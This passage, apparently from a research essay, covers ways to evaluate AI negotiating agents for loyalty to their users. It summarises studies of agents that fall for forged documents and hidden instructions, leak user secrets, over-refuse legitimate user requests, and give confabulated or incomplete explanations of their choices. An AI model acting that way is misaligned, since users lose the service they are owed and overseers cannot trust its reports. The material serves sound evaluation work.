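Two of their budgets show how the check works. In both, the student had 60 tokens. In the first, a token was worth one point to the student and two to the other person. In the second, the values were reversed. Suppose a student passes 10 tokens in the first budget, leaving the student with 50 points and the other person with 20, and passes 50 in the second, leaving the student with 20 and the other person with 50. In the first budget, the student chose 50 to 20 over 20 to 80, which is better than 20 to 50. In the second, the student chose 20 to 50 over 50 to 35, which is better than 50 to 20. No stable preference under which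 more points are better could lead to both choices.

Economists call the rule against such contradictions the generalised axiom of revealed preference, the GARP of the title. They measure how badly somebody breaks the rule using the critical cost efficiency index, a score from 0 to 1. The score is the fraction to which the budgets would have to shrink before the contradiction disappeared. The results the student rejected, 20 to 50 in the cheap budget and 50 to 20 in the expensive one, would each have used only 45 of the 60 tokens, so the student's score is 45/60, or 0.75.

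Only 18 of the 176 students contradicted themselves, and only three scored below 0.95, Andreoni and Miller's threshold for a serious violation. If the students had divided their tokens at random, 78% of those with eight budgets and 95% of those with eleven would have contradicted themselves, so their generosity was clearly more than random error.

They also differed in which pattern they followed consistently. About 23% kept everything in every budget, 14% always equalised the two payoffs, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever could get more out of them. The others came close to one of these patterns.

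The evaluator can give the AI negotiator menus of finished deals that the seller has already agreed to accept, so that bargaining skill doesn't matter. One menu might let the agent give up the user's preferred collection day, which costs the user $5 and saves the seller $20. Another might include a spare lock worth $20 to the user and $5 to the seller. A range of such trades, some of which the agent can make in part, gives it a real chance to contradict itself. The evaluator should then score the agent's consistency against that of a program that picks deals at random.

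An agent that fails this test has no stable concern for the seller that could explain its concessions. Passing proves much less, because an agent that always kept everything for its user would get a perfect score. So would one that handed over a quarter of its tokens in every budget regardless of price, since a person could sensibly choose to spend a quarter of every budget on someone else. A mechanical rule similar to the fixed 30% formula in TERMS-Bench could therefore pass.

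Language models tend to pass tests of consistency easily, so a consistent record is unremarkable in a current model. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models divide 100 points between themselves and another agent on 25 budgets, and repeated the series 100 times with each model. Average consistency scores ranged from 0.968 for the small Llama-3.1-8B to 0.999 for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 0.994. People in comparable studies averaged between 0.860 and 0.967.

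### Fitting values and errors together

The experiments on kindness and confusion estimated how much each contributed to a group's giving, but an evaluator wants an estimate for a single agent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) introduces the Preference-Behavior Model, which produces such an estimate by fitting an agent's values and its errors at the same time.

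The part that describes values is a formula for how good an outcome is for the agent. If X is the agent's own payoff, Y its partner's and E an environmental benefit or cost, the value of the outcome is

U = [m((1 − w)X + wY) − q|X − Y| + rE] / 10.

Here w is the share of the agent's concern for money that goes to the partner, which corresponds to the counterparty weight. The weight m measures how much money matters overall, and r measures how much the environment matters. The agent dislikes a gap between the two payoffs when q is positive and likes one when q is negative. The absolute values of m, q and r add up to 1. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player receives in a round, only sets the scale.

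The other part describes how reliably the agent picks what it values. When there are n options and a single decision, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(k)) + ε/n,

where the sum runs over all n options. The number β is the agent's precision. At zero it chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it chooses the option it values most. The lapse rate ε is the probability that it ignores values altogether and picks any option with equal chance. For games with several rounds, Abels and colleagues add a chance of looking only one round ahead, a discount on later rounds and a tendency to repeat the previous move.

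Suppose a wholly selfish agent divides $10 in whole dollars, with β = 10 and ε = 0.1. Giving away a dollar lowers the outcome's value by 0.1, so apart from lapses, each extra dollar given away makes a choice about 0.37 times as likely. The agent keeps everything only 58% of the time and gives away $1.02 on average. An evaluator who assumed that every choice was deliberate would wrongly credit it with some concern for the other person. As in the public-goods game, the agent cannot give less than nothing, so its errors can only increase what it gives. Errors would make an agent that wanted to give everything away look more selfish than it was.

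Changing the price of giving separates the two explanations. If the selfish agent's gifts are errors, their size depends only on what they cost it, so it will still give up about a dollar when each dollar brings the other person four. An agent with w = 0.3 that made no errors would give nothing when each dollar brings the other person one dollar, and everything when it brings four. Repeating the same decision also helps, because it shows how much an agent's choices vary when nothing has changed.

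To fit the model, a computer tries many combinations of values and error rates and calculates how probable each makes the agent's actual choices. If a combination gives an observed choice a probability of 0.3, the computer multiplies that combination's score by 0.3. The combinations that consistently give the observed choices high probabilities end up the most credible. Abels and colleagues also start by assuming that the agent makes few errors, so concluding that it is confused requires evidence from the data.

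A low contribution to a common pot may come from indifference to others or from failing to think ahead, and the method can't always separate the two because sometimes both explanations fit the data equally well. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making together does not guarantee a unique split between them. An evaluator should therefore report both the best estimate and the range of weights that fit the data just as well.

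### Three models in three games

Abels and colleagues tried their method on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, all small enough for the researchers to run on their own machines. Each model played three games against one scripted partner for one to five rounds and chose a number from 0 to 10 in every round.

The models played a public-goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game. In the collective-risk game, both players could lose some of the tokens they had kept if their joint contributions fell short of a threshold. In the common-pool game, the players drew on a shared resource that could run out. Each game had 500 scenarios with different payoffs, starting wealth and partner behaviour, and the models played 100 of these ten times each.

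The researchers first gave the models personas with known values, to check that the method could find those values. The 24 profiles combined different attitudes to money, other people, inequality and the environment. In the games, personas meant to ignore the partner's payoff (w = 0) averaged 0.052 and those meant to care only about it (w = 1) averaged 0.929, so the method can evidently tell a self-interested agent from one devoted to its partner.

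The method was less good at finer distinctions. Personas meant to put a third of their total weight on money and those meant to put half on it produced almost the same estimates in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. Such errors may come from the method or from models that didn't follow their personas exactly. An evaluator who estimates w = 0.35 for the bicycle agent shouldn't draw strong conclusions from its difference from 0.45.

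Allowing for errors also helped the model predict choices in unseen scenarios. Abels and colleagues' full model did better than a version that fitted only the agents' values and assumed that they planned perfectly and almost never slipped.

The most important result for an evaluator came from models without a persona. Abels and colleagues gave them 15 sets of choice tests of the kind economists use on people, mostly asking them to divide tokens between themselves and a passive recipient or an environmental cause. In these tests, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own money and the other person's (w = 0.5). In all three games, however, the estimate of w was close to zero.

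Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. In every game, the models earned more for themselves in that round than their answers in the choice tests predicted. In the public-goods game, Muse and Qwen also left their partners with much less than predicted. Partners did better in the other two games, but in those games even a selfish player has reasons to avoid a collective loss or an exhausted resource. When a partner's good result also serves the agent's own interests, it is only weak evidence that the agent is concerned for the partner.

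The games may have made the partner seem less like somebody who could benefit, because the instructions disclosed the rule it followed and a model could reasonably have seen it as a mechanism. If so, the games resemble Houser and Kurzban's computer condition, and the models might give more to a partner they thought was a person. But models with altruistic personas did give weight to the same scripted partners, so the script did not rule out concern altogether.

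These agents played for their own tokens rather than for a user, in situations where cooperation could make both sides better off, and they didn't exchange offers. The near-zero weights therefore don't show that the same models would bargain loyally for a user, but they do show that a model's answers in a choice test can be a poor guide to how it acts in a game. Estimates from one game predicted behaviour in the other games better than the choice test did, so an evaluator should estimate w from tasks as close to the actual negotiation as possible.

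### Dividing a fixed sum

The same formula shows which divisions of a fixed sum an agent could want. Let S be the surplus, x the user's part and S − x the counterparty's. Leaving out the environment and the scale, the value of a division is

V(x) = m[(1 − w)x + w(S − x)] − q|2x − S|.

Now move one dollar from the counterparty to the user. If the user has less than half, this changes the value by

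m(1 − 2w) + 2q,

because the dollar also narrows the gap between them by two. If the user already has half or more, the gap widens and the change is

m(1 − 2w) − 2q.

Suppose w is below one half and the agent has no taste for inequality, so that q is zero or positive. As long as the agent cares at all about money or equality, it prefers to move every dollar to the user until the user has half, so it never prefers a division that leaves the user with less. Above half, it prefers either to give the user everything or, if its dislike of inequality is strong enough, to stop at an equal split.

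For the bicycle, S is $400. An agent with w = 0.25, m = 0.6 and q = 0.4 dislikes inequality quite strongly. Its value is 120 at a price of $800, 20 at $600 and 10 at $900. It most prefers an even split, at $800, and would rather take the whole surplus for its user, at $600, than pay $900.

The condition about inequality is necessary because an agent that enjoyed inequality for its own sake could prefer giving the seller everything to splitting the surplus evenly, even with w below one half. Abels and colleagues included personas with this odd trait in their experiment, and the models followed the strongest versions closely.

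If w is exactly one half and q is zero, both changes are zero. A dollar is worth the same to the agent whoever has it, so the agent is indifferent between paying $600, $800 and $1,000. Eleven of the students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment behaved much like this, giving tokens to whoever could get more out of them. When a token was worth the same to both people, six of the 11 kept everything, three split it evenly and one gave it all away. The eleventh split the smaller sum evenly and kept the larger one.

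An agent with modest, even-handed concern would therefore not choose the $900 deal. The agent might have chosen it because it gave the seller's interests heavy weight, was especially concerned about the rent, or disliked inequality and compared the two people's total wealth, not just their gains from this sale. If none of these applies, the price is probably a mistake or a result of pressure. An exactly indifferent agent could also have agreed to $900, but the seller's interests would not have given it a reason to choose that over $800.

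Another innocent explanation is that the agent didn't know the seller's floor. If it guessed that she wouldn't go below $800, it would have seen a $200 surplus and considered $900 the fair midpoint. The evaluator can check this with a separate choice test that tells the agent both reservation prices and that the seller will accept any price between them. If the agent now picks $800, it was probably aiming for an even split in the original negotiation and misjudged the seller's floor.

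An agent that picks $800 could still either dislike inequality or have a weight of one half and happen to settle in the middle. Making it slightly cheaper to give would distinguish the two. If the seller received $1.25 for every dollar the user gave up, an agent with w = 0.5 and no concern for equality would give her everything it could, while an agent that cared mainly about equality would choose the deal in which both gained the same amount.

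### Why generous dictator-game results are weak evidence

The simplest test of generosity is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. If a language model splits the sum evenly, that does not necessarily mean it would be kind to counterparties. In *A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans* (2024), Mei, Xie and colleagues gave versions of ChatGPT the dictator game and several others, including the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. They concluded that the chatbots acted as if they were maximising an average of their own and their partner's payoffs.

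Averaging the two payoffs equally means w = 0.5, and the choice tests that Abels and colleagues ran imply the same weight. But an agent with that weight and no concern for equality is indifferent between all divisions of a fixed sum, so the weight alone can't explain why a model splits $100 evenly or predict how it would divide the surplus from a bicycle sale. The model may have a separate preference for equality, or may have learned that an even split is the expected answer to a famous puzzle.

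Offers in the ultimatum game are even harder to interpret, because a selfish player who fears rejection has good reason to be generous. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues compared the two games in people in 1994 and found that players still gave away 22% to 23% of the money in the dictator game, where nobody could retaliate. That is very close to what Andreoni and Miller found at a price of 1. An evaluator who wants to use an ultimatum game should also run the dictator version, and count only what the agent gives in that version.

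The answers also depend on how the evaluator asks. Wang and colleagues had their four models play dictator, ultimatum and public-goods games and a game about risk. Giving the models a list of options instead of letting them write their own answers significantly changed the results in about half of the games. Assigning them a persona, such as an occupation, also changed their preferences. An agent instructed to represent a buyer already has a sort of persona, so its behaviour without one may not predict how it negotiates for the buyer.

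Finally, the player in a dictator game owns the money, whereas a negotiator handles its user's. A model could be generous with its own money, careful with its user's, and still represent the user well. The evaluator can test for this by rerunning the game with one change, telling the model that the $100 belongs to a user who has asked it to get as much as it fairly can. If the model still gives away $50, it is treating the user's money as its own.

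## Testing for manipulation and the wish to please

In the bicycle example, the agent paid $80 more when the seller would receive the money than when nobody would. A kind agent would do that, but so would an agent that believes every hard-luck story or wants to keep a pleasant seller happy. To find out why the agent paid more, the evaluator can change the seller's situation and manner one at a time and see which changes affect the price.

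### Varying need, evidence and tone

The experiment needs a seller whose words can change without affecting her offers. As in TERMS-Bench, a program should set every price, and a language model should only put the offers into words. Otherwise a warmer seller might also drop her price sooner, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent had responded to the warmth or the price.

Her floor stays at $600, and her situation comes in five versions:

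- She says she no longer cycles.
- She says she is behind on the rent, and the agent has no way of checking.
- She says she is behind on the rent, and a note from a housing charity confirms it.
- She says she is behind on the rent, and the charity's note shows that she isn't.
- She says she no longer cycles, but the charity's note shows that she is behind on the rent.

Her messages should be equally long and equally personal in all five, so that chattiness alone can't explain a difference in price. The uncheckable claim doesn't need separate true and false versions, because the agent would read the same words in both and any difference in price would be due to chance.

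The evaluator then runs each of the five situations in four tones (neutral, warm, hostile and urgent), which makes 20 versions. The urgent seller presses for a quick answer but has no deadline, since a real deadline would be a relevant fact. With 50 runs of each version, the experiment takes 1,000 negotiations. If prices have a standard deviation of $80, as before, the standard error of the difference between two versions is $16. The standard error of the difference between two tones, averaged over all five situations, is about $7.

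Each explanation predicts a different pattern of prices, compared with the neutral seller who no longer cycles:

| Explanation | Confirmed need | Uncheckable claim | Contradicted claim | Need she doesn't mention | Change of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the seller | Higher | Higher if plausible | Same | Higher | Same |
| Credulity | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Same |
| Wish to please | Same | Same | Same | Same | Different |
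| Poor bargaining | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

A claim of need that the evidence contradicts is the best test of credulity, because a credulous agent will pay extra anyway, while one concerned about the other party's needs has a reason not to. A real agent will probably show some of both traits. If its price rises by $120 for a confirmed need and by $90 for a contradicted claim, only $30 of the $120 increase depends on the evidence.

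A seller's need can also lower the price. A seller who has to find the rent by Friday is badly placed to refuse a low offer, and a hard bargainer might take advantage of that. If an agent pays the same with and without the need, the upward and downward effects may therefore be cancelling out. The evaluator can test for this by offering the agent a menu of prices the seller has already agreed to accept, so that the agent has nothing to gain from the seller's weak position.

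Persistence needs a separate test. The seller can mention the rent once, three times or six times without adding anything new, and an agent that pays more after the sixth mention is giving in to repetition. The program must keep her offers the same in all three versions, because a seller who refuses six times to lower her price gives the agent some reason to think that her floor is high.

### Does tone matter in practice?

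The closest published experiment is SovereignNegotiation-Bench, from Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* (2026). An AI agent negotiates refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated user. Each of the 252 situations comes in seven versions. The counterparty cooperates in one and bargains harder in two. The other four change only what the counterparty writes: it invents a deadline, invents a rule that caps its offer, asks for private information on a pretext, or slips instructions for the agent into its message.

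Liu tested 17 open-weight models, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, on 1,435 of the 1,764 scenarios. An agent succeeded if it reached the right outcome without breaking the user's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, while a simple program written with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built succeeded in 92%. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% violated at least one of those three constraints.

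Hidden instructions lowered the success rate most, by 12 percentage points compared with the cooperative counterparty. Requests for private information lowered it by 3 points. Invented deadlines and rules had no significant effect.

That last result could hide an effect of urgency, because success here is pass or fail. An agent with a $1,000 limit passes whether it pays $700 or lets a hurried seller talk it up to $900. TERMS-Bench measured the share of surplus, and wording alone lowered it. Liu's tactics also don't include a plea of need. An evaluator should use Liu's paired design but record the price.

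### Sadness as an irrelevant influence

A message about unpaid rent conveys a fact and is also sad to read. Experiments on people have found that sadness can make them divide money more generously, even when the sadness has nothing to do with the recipient. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for the same effect in small open-weight language models. They induced sadness by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with sadness to the model's internal activity. The model then played a dictator game with between $5 and $15 to divide.

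Models that reasoned before answering gave more when "sad", whichever method the researchers used, while models that answered directly were less consistent. The recipient's circumstances were the same throughout, so the extra giving can't have been a response to need.

These models were dividing pretend money of their own, not negotiating for anyone. Sadness also led Qwen3-4B, the model Tak and colleagues studied most closely, to reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, so it doesn't simply make a model softer. Still, the effect is a good reason to add a version of the bicycle experiment in which the seller says she no longer cycles and the agent has just read a sad news story about strangers. If the story raises the price as much as a confirmed need does, the agent's concession has more to do with mood than with the seller.

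### Deceived or weak?

A well-meaning agent can believe a convincing lie, so the test is whether it reasonably used the evidence it had. That depends partly on how plausible the lie was.

Take an agent with a counterparty weight of 0.25. As the original example showed, it should pay extra only if a dollar counts at least three times as much in the seller's hands as in the user's. Suppose it counts four times as much if she is really behind on the rent, and the same as the user's if she isn't. If p is the probability that her story is true, her dollar counts on average

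4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

times as much, which exceeds 3 only when p is above two thirds. An agent that expects half of such stories to be true should therefore pay nothing extra on the story alone.

Suppose that 90% of sellers who are truly behind could produce a letter from the landlord, and 10% of liars could forge one. If the seller produces a letter, p rises to 0.9 and the agent should help. If she can't, p falls to 0.1. A liar with a forged letter would also get the money, but the agent would have been deceived despite taking reasonable care.

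To test whether an agent checks a seller's claim to be behind on the rent, the evaluator can vary the availability of evidence against it. In the first version there is no such evidence, in the second the agent can easily look it up, and in the third it is already in the agent's instructions. An agent that pays extra only in the first version may be trusting, but it uses evidence when it is available. If it also pays extra in the second because it never looked, it was careless. If it pays extra in the third, it either misunderstood the evidence or gave in despite it. To tell which, the evaluator can show the same material to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the seller is behind on the rent. If the copy answers no, the agent probably didn't misunderstand the evidence.

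Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, also define manipulation by the use of evidence. They say outside material manipulates an agent when it displaces the evidence the user has authorised the agent to rely on, whether or not the material is true. Some of the 10,298 samples in their benchmark test whether an agent leaks its user's secrets, and others test whether it resists manipulation. In the manipulation tests, which cover settings such as financial advice and shopping, the researchers work out the right decision from clean evidence, then add manipulative material and check whether the agent still makes that decision.

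Claude Opus 4.8 made the right decision 87.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.1%. Three small open models were right 52% to 59% of the time, and 66% to 80% after Huang and colleagues trained them for the task. The trained models based nearly all their stated reasons on clean evidence, but some resisted the manipulation and still drew the wrong conclusion from that evidence. An evaluator should therefore also run each case without the manipulative material to see how many mistakes the agent still makes.

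The definition fits poorly when the outside material is a plea of need and the user never authorised the agent to consider the seller's circumstances. A true story about rent would then count as manipulation, though it is more accurate to say the agent made an unauthorised concession for a relevant reason. The definition works better when the user has agreed to help sellers in real difficulty. The charity's note is then authorised evidence, and an agent that lets the seller's story override it has failed.

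An AI negotiator can try to accept a bad deal even when it hasn't been lied to. In bargaining experiments described in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money in 13 negotiations, and safeguards blocked all 13. The agent knew its own cost or the item's value to it, so it could have seen that those deals were bad without judging the other side's honesty.

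### Gullible agents can still get good prices

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) systematically assessed credulity by reading the conversations and also recorded the prices, and the two methods gave different results. An evaluator who only reads the conversation could therefore misjudge credulity.

Five models haggled over cheap groceries such as rice and soap, with copies of the same model playing buyer and seller. Each model took part in 320 negotiations of up to six rounds. Sometimes both sides knew each other's reservation price, sometimes only one did, and sometimes neither. GPT-5.2, one of the five, also scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4 in every conversation where at least one side didn't know the other's reservation price.

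When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed agents scored between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The uninformed agents still took 58% to 70% of the surplus, though one would expect them to lose money given those scores.

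Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents drifted towards ambitious offers that their counterparties made out of ignorance. Kindness doesn't explain those concessions well, because the agents making them were also trying to mislead the other side. For the bicycle agent, this means a trusting message doesn't prove that the seller's story raised the price. To find out whether it did, the evaluator has to compare the price with and without the story.

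### The newsroom shop

Wall Street Journal journalists tested an AI shopkeeper's resistance less formally, and talked it into giving away its stock. In November 2025, Anthropic installed a vending machine in their newsroom, run by a version of Claude called Claudius that ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Futurism reports that its instructions were to generate profits. According to the newspaper's article, republished by To Vima, the giveaway took only days, and Claudius had bought the PlayStation 5 it gave away because customers persuaded it that this was marketing.

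Nearly 70 journalists took part. According to PYMNTS, they got every price down to zero twice, once by appealing to political ideals and once with forged board minutes that suspended the authority of the AI agent supervising Claudius. In a passage quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), the paper's director of data journalism accused Claudius of breaking a clearly fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it complied. The experiment ended after three weeks with the shop more than $1,000 in the red.

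Concern for others hardly explains this, since journalists don't need a free games console and Claudius had instructions to make money. Deception explains some of it, because forged minutes might fool a human shopkeeper too, although a careful one would probably call a director before giving the stock away. The political appeal contained nothing an honest shopkeeper could have mistaken for permission, so giving in to it looks more like weakness.

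But the newsroom had no comparison group of customers who asked for free goods just as persistently without offering a story, so we can't tell how much the forgeries added to the effect of persistence alone. The customers were also trying to break the machine, unlike most people selling second-hand bicycles.

### Swapping sides

Someone who thinks people behind on their rent deserve a better price should think so whichever side they represent. The evaluator can check whether the agent is consistent in this way by having it represent the seller.

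Suppose an agent acting for a buyer chooses $900 from a menu of $700, $800 and $900, apparently because the seller is behind on the rent. The agent then acts for that seller with the same menu. The buyer isn't short of money and will accept any of the three prices, so the seller's need and the agent's duty to her both favour $900. If the agent picks $800, it is favouring whoever the other party is, and the seller's rent was probably not the reason for the original concession.

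The evaluator can also keep the agent on the buyer's side but say that the buyer, like the seller, is behind on the rent. The seller's need is then no longer a reason for the buyer to pay more. An agent that still chooses $900 is taking the seller's hardship into account but ignoring its own user's.

The agent should be able to pass these tests without pleading on its user's behalf. Telling a buyer that the seller is desperate for money could lower the price the seller gets, and Liu counts revealing such a weakness as a breach of confidentiality. The evaluator should judge the agent by the price it chooses.

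A model can also favor the other side, whether it is buying or selling, when nobody is in need. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell everyday items such as mugs and notebooks, and the highest price it would pay for them. On average, it would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. People usually do the opposite, wanting more for something they own than they would pay for it. The researchers suggest that training a model to be helpful may teach it to name a price that seems fair to the other person.

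Negotiations between two copies of a model can hide this softness, because two equally soft copies would split the surplus about as evenly as two equally tough ones. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, buyers took 50% to 56% of the surplus when both sides knew each other's limits. The evaluator therefore needs to test the agent as both buyer and seller against the same fixed counterparty.

### Agents too suspicious to help

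Developers can make an agent harder to manipulate by making it more suspicious, but it may then serve its own user less well. Li and Shi (2026) measured both effects in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* using PrincipalBench, a set of 75 scenarios in which an agent represents a user while a language model playing the counterparty probes, flatters and pressures it. They regard giving way under such pressure as a form of sycophancy. In some scenarios, the agent can fail only by refusing a reasonable request from its own user, such as summarising the user's notes. Without these scenarios, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

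The main comparison covered 13 models on 36 of the scenarios, each with three different prompts. A model caused "harm" if it failed its user by leaking a secret, giving in or refusing to help. Nine models caused harm in at most 19.5% of cases. The rates for the other four were 46.0% for GLM-4.6, 53.6% for GPT-5-mini, 71.1% for GPT-5 and 75.3% for Qwen3.5-27B.

The three worst models refused legitimate requests in 67% of cases and leaked secrets in only 3%, while the nine best refused in 14% and leaked in 12%. GPT-5's 71.1% is therefore not evidence that it tends to give in to strangers. Li and Shi didn't test the same models without a counterparty, so the three worst may be just as unhelpful in ordinary conversation.

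Li and Shi also wrote a seven-rule loyalty prompt that tells the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger and its credentials and urgency as negotiating tactics. The prompt reduced harm for some models, but the three that already refused too much either did not improve or got worse. In 12 scenarios designed to expose the problem, agents using the prompt turned down their own user in nine, apparently mistaking the user for the adversary. Labelling each message with its sender reduced the number to three.

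When Liu gave the same prompt to Qwen3.5-9B, the model breached fewer duties but closed 26% of deals instead of 59%, and its overall success rate fell by 7 points. A user who wants to make a sale might therefore prefer the less careful agent.

Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against a simulated opponent and then tested it on PrincipalBench. Its refusals of legitimate requests fell from 41.7% to 11.1%, and its leaks fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%. Li and Shi may therefore have been too pessimistic when they concluded, after several attempts to fix the problem through training, that fewer leaks inevitably mean more refusals.

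Training a model to negotiate harder can also make it less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where Anthropic reports that this happened inadvertently when it trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and resistance to hostile agents. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at getting good deals. Consistent with this account, Opus 4.7 had the lowest average honesty score of the five models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study.

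Learning to bargain harder does not necessarily make an agent less gullible. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model purely to maximise its profit as a buyer, it got much better prices and became less honest. It also became slightly more gullible when neither side knew the other's limit.

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can tell a counterparty in real need from one who is pretending. An agent that treats every plea as a trick would do well on resisting manipulation, but it would also pay nothing extra to a seller whose arrears a charity had confirmed. A user who never authorised generosity would lose nothing, but if the user had set aside $100 for sellers in real difficulty, the agent would be ignoring part of its instructions.

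The evaluator should report two error rates for an agent with permission to help the other side: how often it pays extra when the evidence contradicts a claim, and how often it refuses to pay extra when the evidence confirms the need. Suppose a new prompt cuts the first rate from 40% to 5% but raises the second from 10% to 90%. The first rate fell because the agent almost stopped helping anyone, not because it got better at spotting lies.

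Some suspicion of sellers who plead hardship is reasonable, and it may become more reasonable. If sellers' AI agents keep their clients' weaknesses confidential, many sellers who are short of money will never mention it, so a larger share of the pleas that buyers' agents hear may be false. Asking for proof helps, but demanding a stranger's rent statement over a second-hand bicycle is intrusive, and an agent loyal to the seller might refuse to provide it.

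Sometimes the agent can help without knowing whether the story is true. It could offer to pay today instead of next week, which makes almost no difference to most users but helps a lot if the seller's rent is due on Friday. If the seller would rather have another $100 next week, the agent has some reason to doubt that Friday's rent is the problem.

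## Checking the agent's stated reasons and internal workings

Asking the agent why it paid $900 would be much quicker than running a thousand negotiations. Most agents will answer readily, and many also write out their reasoning before each offer. If the model is open, so that anyone can download and run it, the evaluator can also examine the internal activity that produced the offer. All of this evidence is worth collecting, but evaluators can easily read too much into it.

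### Why "I wanted a fair outcome" may be an excuse

People often misreport their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned position. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that language models do something similar when they explain themselves.

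When an evaluator asks an AI negotiator why it paid $900, the model reads the conversation, which now includes the $900, and writes a plausible answer. Fairness is a plausible reason for paying a high price, so the model may well cite it even if it paid only because it ran out of counteroffers.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed how this can happen. He told two open models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state every time and that state could not contain a different choice for each run. Yet when he asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. Once an answer was in the conversation, the models kept to it about 99% of the time, and their explanations justified it.

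Stated reasons can still be informative. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random preferences over five features, which the model could learn only from examples of choices. When the researchers asked how heavily it weighed each feature, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights implied by its choices. The correlation was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, so the trained model wasn't just guessing what most people want. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

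But an agent can follow its intended preferences and still report them inaccurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the exercise with an open model at two stages of its training. The model's choices matched the intended preferences at both stages, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.92. The correlation between its reports and its choices was 0.25 at the earlier stage and 0.83 at the later one. An agent that claims to give the seller a quarter of its concern may therefore be right or badly wrong, so the evaluator has to compare the claim with the weight estimated from the agent's choices.

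A frank confession is no more reliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six leading models tried to pick out a teenager's writing, then explained their reasoning after learning the answer. DeepSeek V4 used words like "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six.

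### A procedure for testing a stated reason

Before the first offer, the evaluator should have the agent write a private note stating its target price, the most it will pay, and anything that would make it pay more. The note needs to be written because an agent can claim to have a target in mind without having one, as Shkolnikov's models did.

Writing the note may change how the agent bargains. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment on affordable housing in which between a fifth and over a third of the models' main choices changed when they were asked for a rationale before answering. The evaluator should therefore run the negotiation both with and without the note. If the agent pays $900 without the note and $780 with it, the note has made the agent firmer, and the target written in it is weak evidence of why the agent normally pays $900.

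Suppose the average price is the same either way. In its note, the agent sets a target of $700 and a limit of $800, and gives only the bicycle's condition as a reason to go higher. It then pays $900 and says it wanted a fair outcome. The mismatch is suspicious but not conclusive, because the agent learned about the rent after writing the note and could reasonably have changed its mind.

The evaluator can change the fact the agent cited and run the negotiation again. If the agent cited the rent and pays $720 when the seller doesn't mention rent, the explanation holds up. If the agent still pays $890, the rent was mostly an excuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a similar check on written reasoning.

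The evaluator should also change something the agent didn't cite. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. If removing the seller's compliments lowers the price as much as removing the rent does, an explanation that mentions only the rent is incomplete.

"Fair" is too vague to test, so the evaluator has to ask the agent what price would have been fair and why. If the agent says it wanted an even split, the evaluator can tell it both reservation prices and vary the seller's floor. An even split would change the price as the floor changes, so an agent that pays $900 whether the floor is $600 or $880 isn't following the rule it gave.

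Another check is to ask the agent to explain a choice it didn't make. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the researchers had secretly switched. The evaluator can edit the transcript so that the agent appears to have paid $950, then ask why. If the agent again says that it wanted a fair outcome, its explanation of the $900 is very weak evidence of its actual reason.

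Another useful check is to show the transcript to a different model and ask why the buyer paid $900. If that model gives the same reason, the agent's explanation may add nothing to what any reader would infer from the conversation.

### What the agent tells its user

In a good report, the agent would tell the user that a lower price was probably available, roughly how much extra it paid, who benefited and why. A report like "I bought the bicycle for $900, under your $1,000 limit" is true but omits all of this.

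If the agent does say how much it gave up, the evaluator can check the figure. Suppose it pays three sellers $900 each, when its best-effort prices with them are $700, $780 and $850, and reports giving up about $200, $110 and $60. The real figures are $200, $120 and $50, so its estimates are close. An agent that had misjudged the sellers would be unlikely to get them right, so accurate reports are evidence against confusion. Like any disclosure, though, they don't rule out sycophancy.

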